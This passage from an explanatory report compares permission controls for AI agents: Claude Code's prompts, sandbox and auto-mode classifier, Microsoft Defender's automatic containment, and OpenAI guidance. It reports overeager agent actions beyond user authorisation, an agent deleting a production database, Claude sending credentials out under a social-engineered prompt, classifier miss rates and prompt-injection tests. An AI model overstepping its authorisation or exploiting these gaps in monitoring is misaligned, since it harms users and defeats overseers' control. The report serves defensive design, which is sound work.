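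Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs still started in Manual mode, which uses permission prompts.

### Asking the user

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users and administrators can change this with three kinds of rule, which Anthropic's documentation describes:

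- An *allow* rule lets a matching action run without a prompt.
- An *ask* rule forces a prompt.
- A *deny* rule blocks the action.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. As in Cedar, a permission therefore cannot override a prohibition. A deny rule that names a whole tool also removes it from the tools shown to the model.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

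The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them, so measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped using prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

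Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence that attention declines, but the 13.6% may not hold for developers at work. The testers had none of their own code to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

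The same post gives a newer approval rate of 97% for permission prompts and compares it with plans, the proposals that Claude can write before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. It doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully for danger, because a user may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they want.

Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of checking each step, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That works when a mistake takes a while to develop, but PocketOS's agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, which left little time for anyone to intervene.

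### Limits from the operating system

Lecture slides from UT Austin separate two questions for any permission system: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. Prompts address only the second. The sandbox addresses the first, by having the operating system restrict each shell command and every program it starts. Anthropic's documentation gives these defaults:

| Access | What a sandboxed command can do |
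|---|---|
| Writing files | Write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but not to Claude Code's own settings and similar protected files |
| Reading files | Read nearly everything on the computer, including stored credentials, unless the user restricts them |
| Network | Connect only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host against a list that starts empty |

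Protecting settings files matters because a command that could edit them could expand its own permissions. Users can also set the sandbox to give commands placeholders instead of real credentials, much as Microsoft does for its operations agent.

Anthropic reported in its post introducing the sandbox that the feature cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The post doesn't include the number of sessions or the kind of work they involved. A team whose commands constantly need new hosts would see a smaller reduction.

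Some legitimate work fails in the sandbox or needs an exception:

| Work | Problem | Documented remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, which runs software in containers | Incompatible with the sandbox | Exclude the necessary commands |
| Tests with Jest | The file watcher Watchman makes them hang or fail | Turn Watchman off |
| Git over SSH on macOS | Cannot connect, even to an allowed host | Switch to HTTPS |
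| Most database clients | Ignore the proxy and so cannot connect | Exclude the command |
| A server on the same computer | Commands cannot reach it directly | Change a setting on macOS, or exclude the command on Linux |
| Cloud tools such as `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | May fail to verify secure connections | Exclude the tool |

An excluded command runs with the user's full access, so each exclusion removes the hard limit for that command. A tool that needs only one more folder or host can often stay in the sandbox with an exception for just that folder or host.

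The sandbox boundary also has exceptions by default. A command that needs a new host can trigger a prompt, and Claude may ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both options, but more work then fails.

The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. It covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file tools or MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The documentation includes test commands that should fail if the sandbox is working. Anthropic's hacking tests lacked this kind of check.

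Anthropic chose stronger isolation for Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, because Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic found that the virtual machine also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

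### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. It applies deny, ask and allow rules first, though Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let almost any code run. It then allows most reads and edits inside the project and sends everything else to the classifier, a separate language model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, permission prompts resume.

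The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instruction file. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. Such explanations misled Anthropic's older monitor when it reviewed the hacking incidents. The classifier also doesn't see the results of tool calls, which keeps an attacker's text in a file or web page from reaching it. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

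Anthropic published these error rates:

| Stage | Legitimate actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised, such as using a credential the agent happened to find. Anthropic had only 52 of these, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The last column uses 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data out, many of them disguised.

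The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure but also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence about harm that both the user and later reviewers overlooked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the classifier's instructions that might have fixed this had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits.

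Anthropic later reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester refused. Anthropic also reported a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked the classifier with artificial examples and found a miss rate of 12%. The rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting.

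Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions include riskier work, which would produce some of the gap even if the two methods were equally good.

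A prompt injection test provides even less evidence about the classifier. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the models had no such check, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. A similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

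In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, which saves users a lot of attention. But each check adds a call to another model before the action runs, and someone has to describe the company's trusted systems in the settings. Until then, the classifier treats almost everything outside the project as external and may block an ordinary upload to the company's own storage.

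### A thousand actions under each method

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each of which would cause a prompt in Manual mode, and that 10 of them are harmful. The volumes are invented, and the calculation uses these rates:

- Users refuse 13.6% of harmful requests, like Anthropic's testers, and 7% of legitimate ones, in line with the 93% approval rate.
- The sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, to 160. Six of the harmful actions would cross its boundary, and four stay inside it. This split is a guess, because Anthropic has published no figure for it.
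- Auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones.

| Method | Harmful actions that go through | Legitimate actions stopped | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 8.6 | 69 | 1,000 |
| Sandbox, with a prompt at the boundary | 9.2 | 11 | 160 |
| Sandbox, with everything at the boundary refused | 4 | Up to 154 | 0 |
| Auto mode | 1.7 | 4 | 0, unless repeated blocks bring back prompts |
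| Auto mode inside the strict sandbox | 0.7 | Up to 157 | 0, unless repeated blocks bring back prompts |

At ten seconds each, 1,000 decisions take nearly three hours and 160 take 27 minutes. The sandbox with prompts saves most of that time but lets slightly more harm through, because the user is no longer asked about four harmful actions and still approves most of the other harmful ones. However, the count doesn't measure severity. An action inside the sandbox can ruin the project folder but cannot write to the rest of the computer.

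Refusing everything at the boundary stops all six crossings, regardless of the user's or the model's judgment. It also stops up to 154 legitimate actions until someone lists the folders and hosts the work needs. That setup largely determines whether a strict sandbox is practical.

Auto mode does better than prompts in this comparison, but only for inattentive users. Someone who catches more than 83% of harmful actions does better than the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that for careful reviewers auto mode is "arguably a regression". The classifier's 17% miss rate was also measured on subtler commands than the clearly dangerous ones used for the human figure. On the testers' commands, auto mode would let 1.1 harmful actions through instead of 1.7.

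The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harmful actions are. In the example, auto mode blocks about 12 actions, eight of them correctly. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, it would block about five, and four of those would be false alarms. At Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions included a denial. We can't tell how useful those denials were without knowing which were correct, though Vorwerck presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is effective.

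The classifier also depends on the user's request being genuine. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic could stop such an attack, because the instruction appeared to come from the user. It has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks, but this works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

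In May, Anthropic described auto mode as one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Auto mode is now the default, but users have to turn the sandbox on themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* does not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode and calls a sandbox additional protection. Users who want both also need the sandbox's strict settings. Without them, the classifier can approve new hosts for a command or let the command run outside the sandbox, so the hard limit depends on a probabilistic check.

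### "Never do X" as an instruction and as a deny rule

Suppose the alert agent runs in Claude Code and isolates machines through an MCP server called `security`. Its owner could write "Never isolate DC01" in `CLAUDE.md`, the project's instruction file, or create this deny rule:

```
mcp__security__isolate_machine(machine:DC01)
```

The instruction is a written rule. The deny rule is a hard limit, so Claude Code rejects any call that names DC01 in that field.

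According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for an MCP tool's argument works only if it is passed as an option when Claude Code starts. If the owner puts it in a settings file, Claude Code skips it and lists it as invalid, which leaves DC01 unprotected. The owner could test a similar rule on a spare machine before relying on this one. A rule that denies the whole isolation tool does work in a settings file, including the *managed settings* that an administrator controls and users cannot override, but it would also stop the agent from isolating laptops.

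An instruction in `CLAUDE.md` has more effect in auto mode than in Manual mode, because the classifier also reads the file and may still apply the instruction if Claude overlooks it. This makes a mistake less likely, but Claude and the classifier are both language models and could both miss it. An instruction given only in conversation is even less reliable, because it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

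Auto mode has its own list of prohibitions, `hard_deny`, which Anthropic's documentation describes as unconditional, meaning that neither the user's wishes nor an exception can override them. But the prohibitions are written in ordinary language, and the classifier has to recognise that an action fits one, so they are probabilistic checks rather than hard limits. For actions that must never run, the same documentation advises administrators to put a deny rule in managed settings. Claude Code applies that rule before it consults the classifier.

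Like Microsoft's tool access policies, deny rules for shell commands match only text, so they need support from the sandbox. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and let the classifier decide the rest.

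## Automatic containment of attacks in Microsoft Defender

A deny rule that keeps an agent from isolating DC01 also keeps it from cutting off an intruder who has taken over DC01. Customers of Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, face a similar trade-off when they forbid it from acting on chosen machines. Defender can isolate machines and disable accounts without asking anyone, a feature Microsoft calls *automatic attack disruption*. It takes the same kinds of security action as the alert agent, but it isn't a language-model agent. It chooses among built-in responses using several kinds of machine-learning model, including decision trees and small language models.

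### How Defender responds to an attack

According to Microsoft, attack disruption works in three stages. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker is using, and then contains them. The main actions differ in where the block sits and how it ends:

| Action | What enforces it | How it ends |
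|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from it | Someone releases it |
| Contain an IP address | The same machines refuse traffic to and from a machine that Defender doesn't manage | Someone undoes it |
| Isolate a device | The device drops nearly all traffic except to security services | A time limit expires, or someone releases it |
| Disable a user | The company's login system suspends the account | Someone enables the account |
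| Contain a user | Machines running Defender refuse the account's network logins and end its remote sessions | It expires within five days, or someone undoes it |

A contained laptop can still communicate with any machine that doesn't run Defender. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* says that details of a newly contained device can take up to five minutes to reach the machines that have to block it. Isolation doesn't depend on other machines, but it can disrupt more than intended. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts them all off, and a device that reaches the internet through a web proxy might not recover from isolation.

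Automatic isolation is the newest of these actions and currently covers only workstations. Microsoft added it because more attacks were starting with malicious code on the device itself. Suspending the user's account doesn't stop code that is already running there.

Security staff can reverse every automatic action, but not always quickly. Releasing a contained user requires the Global Administrator role, which few people should have because Microsoft advises companies to reserve it for emergencies. If an isolated Windows machine has stopped responding, an administrator can download a release script that works only on that machine and expires after three days.

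Microsoft also warns that an attacker may resume if staff release a machine before they finish investigating. A company's own software can also reverse an action too early. In Microsoft's example, a program that regularly checks that all current employees have working accounts could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled.

### How Defender treats domain controllers

AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, explains that fully isolating a domain controller could disrupt the business, so Defender identifies the server's role and restricts only the network functions that the attacker is using, by blocking particular ports and directions of traffic. In principle, DC01 could keep answering login requests while other machines refused the connections that ransomware uses to spread from it. Microsoft applies the same approach to the servers that translate network names into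 addresses and those that assign addresses to machines.

Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer in which this mattered:

1. The attacker obtained a domain administrator's account, logged in to a domain controller and created two more administrator accounts.
2. When the attacker tried to run ransomware on the domain controller, Defender contained the stolen account, one of the new accounts and the device that the attacker was connecting from.
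3. The attacker logged in with the other new account and started encrypting machines across the network.
4. Defender contained that account and the domain controller, which blocked the encryption on the targeted machines that ran Defender.

The attack continued after Defender contained two accounts and the attacker's device, because the attacker still had another administrator account. Defender contained the last account and the domain controller together, so the case doesn't show whether containing the account alone would have been enough at that point.

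Microsoft reports in the same post that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. Microsoft later gave the same 78% figure for all high-value assets, including domain controllers, so the rate for domain controllers alone is uncertain. Domain controllers are the servers that companies are most afraid to take offline, and attackers particularly want to control them.

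### Published accuracy and speed

Microsoft has published two accuracy figures for Defender that are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 it said that Defender disrupts ransomware only when it is more than 99.99% confident of an attack, but did not explain how it measured this. Microsoft's overview of attack disruption now gives a figure of 99% or higher and defines it as *precision*, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. If both figures measured precision, fewer than one in 10,000 alarms would be false under the older figure and at most one in 100 under the newer one.

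The 99% figure is more useful because Microsoft defines it and bases it on production data. However, Microsoft uses both machine-learning outputs and expert review to sort true alarms from false ones. If those models make the same mistakes as a detector, Microsoft may count some false alarms as correct.

Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses. Microsoft's published material gives no miss rate, no count of false containments and no separate precision figure for domain controllers. DorFenigshtein (2025) argues in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that critical servers have less routine activity, so an alert there is more likely to be genuine. But Microsoft also uses this reasoning to act on weaker signals, which could increase false alarms.

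DorFenigshtein reports that the special treatment of critical servers let Defender disrupt attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents that triggered this treatment, and catch attacks it would previously have missed in another 40%. Without the number of incidents or false containments, readers can't tell from these percentages whether acting on weaker signals was worthwhile.

For speed, Microsoft claims an average of three minutes to disrupt ransomware, again without a method or sample size. It has published a detailed timeline for one case at QNET, a direct-selling company:

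| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detectors raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the device |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation |
| 09:25:28 | The device is offline |

Isolation took 128 seconds from detection, including 102 seconds for the decision. This doesn't count the time the attacker had before detection. According to the post's timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, which would have given the attacker between one and 53 minutes. But another part of the post gives the opening time as 09:23:20, so it is unclear how long the attacker had. A single success chosen by the vendor also can't establish a typical response time.

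### Excluding a machine from containment

Customers who fear a false containment can exclude accounts, IP addresses or groups of devices from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, and notes that excluding a device group also affects Defender's automated investigations on those devices. Customers have to open a support case to turn off attack disruption completely. They still receive the alerts afterward, but Defender takes no automatic action.

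Device groups in Defender have several automation levels, but none of the documented levels makes automatic containment wait for a person's approval. Microsoft's configuration guide explains that attack disruption acts without approval at every Semi level, including "Semi - require approval for all folders". An administrator who chooses that level for domain controllers might wrongly expect Defender to ask before containing one. To prevent automatic containment, the administrator has to choose "No automated response".

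Microsoft is also previewing a stricter control for vital servers. When a company installs Defender on such a server, it can choose which remote response actions the server will accept, and nobody can change that choice after deployment. If the company left out isolation for DC01, the server would reject an isolation command from the alert agent or from an intruder with a stolen administrator account. The company would also be unable to isolate DC01 remotely through Defender if that became the right decision. A company should also test whether this control affects Defender's automatic containment, which it may want to keep.

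An exclusion prevents Defender from taking a server offline, but an intruder on the server can still do so until a person responds. Microsoft handles accounts and devices separately, so Defender can still contain the accounts an intruder uses on an excluded server. The intruder who attacked the manufacturer got around that for a while by having another account ready.

Attackers may also use containment to disrupt the company. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker can trigger high-confidence detections so that an automated defence disables the company's own access. A precision figure might not reveal this problem, because the attack is real and the alarm counts as correct.

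### When an exclusion costs more than it saves

Suppose that a company is deciding whether to exclude DC01 from a system that isolates compromised servers completely. The figures are invented:

- The system wrongly isolates DC01 once every ten years on average. Each time, the outage costs $100,000 before someone reverses it.
- An intruder takes over DC01 once every 20 years on average, and the system always detects it.
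- The system contains the intruder three minutes after detection. If DC01 is excluded, a person does so after *D* minutes.
- Each additional minute costs $10,000, up to $3 million per attack.

The exclusion saves 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 a year in avoided outages. Until the damage reaches its maximum, the exclusion also costs 0.05 × $10,000 × (*D* − 3) a year, or $500 for each minute of additional delay. The two amounts are equal when *D* is 23 minutes, so the exclusion is worthwhile only if a person reliably acts faster than that.

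If partial containment lets DC01 keep answering logins, a false containment might cost $5,000 instead of $100,000. The exclusion would then save only $500 a year, and it would be justified only if a person could act within four minutes.

| A person acts after | Additional damage per year | Effect of the exclusion if a false containment costs $100,000 | Effect if it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
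| 10 minutes | $3,500 | Saves $6,500 | Costs $3,000 |
| 23 minutes | $10,000 | Breaks even | Costs $9,500 |
| 1 hour | $28,500 | Costs $18,500 | Costs $28,000 |
| 8 hours | $150,000 | Costs $140,000 | Costs $149,500 |

If the company responds in ten minutes by day and eight hours at night, and attacks are split evenly between day and night, the additional damage averages $76,750 a year, nearly all of it from night attacks. Attackers who know that the response is slower at night will prefer to strike then. The company could exclude DC01 only while staff are on duty, but then a person or program would need permission to change the exclusion, and an intruder could try to steal that permission.

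These invented rates favor the exclusion. Over 20 years, the system would isolate DC01 twice by mistake and once correctly, a precision of 33%. At 99% precision, it would make 99 correct isolations for every mistake. An exclusion would then be worthwhile only if one false isolation did more than 99 times the harm that automatic action prevents in one attack. In the example, that would require a person to act within about six seconds of when the system would have acted.

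However, as with auto mode's blocks, precision is lower where attacks are rare, so the 99% may not hold for a company that attackers seldom target. Some outages also do far more harm than the example assumes, such as those of a server that hospital equipment depends on. Excluding such a server can make sense, especially if someone is always on duty to respond. For an ordinary company's domain controller, partial containment is usually the better choice, because it greatly reduces the harm from a mistake and still acts at night.

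### Three measures of what an agent can do

Decisions about an agent's permissions involve the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, recommends limiting automated response to containment that is well bounded and approved in advance. People should decide about serious or ambiguous incidents. The guide offers three measures for comparing agents:

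- The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible once the company's controls are in force.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

Suppose the alert agent's company has 800 laptops, all in the agent's reachable surface, and its gateway allows five isolations an hour. The limit renews every hour without any new decision, so if nobody intervened, the agent could isolate every laptop in 160 hours, just under a week. The maximum completed effect is therefore 800 laptops offline. If a person has to renew the limit after every five isolations, the maximum completed effect falls to five laptops.

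The effective blast radius extends beyond the laptops because it includes any harm the agent could do through its other permitted actions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if the agent needs approval to send a reply, it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. The alert agent's access to security logs creates a similar risk, even though reading a log changes nothing.

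### Sorting eight actions

The table applies these measures to the alert agent. "Unavailable" means that no approval can make the agent's request succeed.

| Action | Decision | Enforcement point | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | Allowed | The log service, which gives the agent a read-only credential | It changes nothing, and investigation depends on it | The agent misses evidence in logs it can't read |
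| Scan a staff laptop for malware | Allowed | The gateway, which checks the name against a list of laptops | The effect is small and ends with the scan | The laptop may run slowly during the scan |
| Isolate a staff laptop | Allowed five times, until a person renews the limit | The gateway, which checks the list and keeps the count | Delay lets malware spread, and staff can reverse a mistake | An employee may lose work time, and a sixth infected laptop has to wait |
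| Disable an employee's account | Approval | The gateway in front of the login system | It can lock the employee out of every company system | An intruder can keep using the account until an analyst responds |
| Release a machine from isolation | Approval | The gateway in front of the isolation service | An intruder may still be on the machine | After a false alarm, the employee waits longer |
| Isolate a domain controller | Unavailable | The domain controller, which refuses the command | Nobody could log in | If full isolation is necessary, a person has to do it another way |
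| Use a domain administrator's credential | Unavailable | The credential store, which never issues it to the agent | It would extend the reachable surface to almost every machine | Staff have to carry out any repair that needs it |
| Scan an outside address | Unavailable | The egress proxy | The address may belong to an uninvolved person or company | Analysts have to investigate the address themselves |

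None of these limits relies on the prompt. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits and not to rely on an advisory check alone for anything that must never happen automatically. Rules like those in Amazon's gateway could express the limits on laptops, and a narrowly scoped token covers reading logs.

Releasing an isolated laptop can be risky even though it restores normal service, because an intruder who has been cut off wants it released and could plant a message in a log saying that it is clean. The intruder gains much less from having a compromised laptop isolated. An agent can therefore be allowed to isolate laptops on its own but need approval to release them, even though release is technically just the reverse of isolation.

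Defender can disable accounts automatically, while the alert agent needs an analyst's approval because it is vulnerable to prompt injection. Defender is harder to mislead because it compares signals from several sources, although Enriquez's work suggests that attackers can manipulate this kind of system too. Waiting for approval is also less risky when Defender is running, since Defender may contain the account before an analyst responds.

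The ban on isolating domain controllers would also be dangerous if the agent were the only defence at night. But Defender can still partially contain DC01, so the company loses little by denying the agent full isolation. The company should therefore restrict the agent without excluding DC01 from Defender.

Actions can also be riskier in combination than separately. OpenAI warns that an agent with access to sensitive data could leak it if the agent can also send information outside. Reading logs is acceptable here partly because the egress proxy blocks outside addresses. If a later update let the agent send email, the company would have to reconsider the agent's access to the logs, even though the log tool had not changed.

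Requiring approval for the two actions will work only if analysts read the requests, so the company has to keep requests rare enough to avoid approval fatigue. Before the agent starts work, the company can count how often each request would occur. If the agent would ask to release 40 laptops a day, for instance, the company might let isolation expire automatically in low-risk cases, after a time limit that the agent can't change. A shorter limit saves analysts' time but carries more risk, because an intruder might still be on a laptop when its isolation expires.

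The company also needs a way to stop the agent if it starts isolating healthy laptops. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. The company therefore has to end the task and revoke the agent's credentials, then release the laptops it isolated by mistake.
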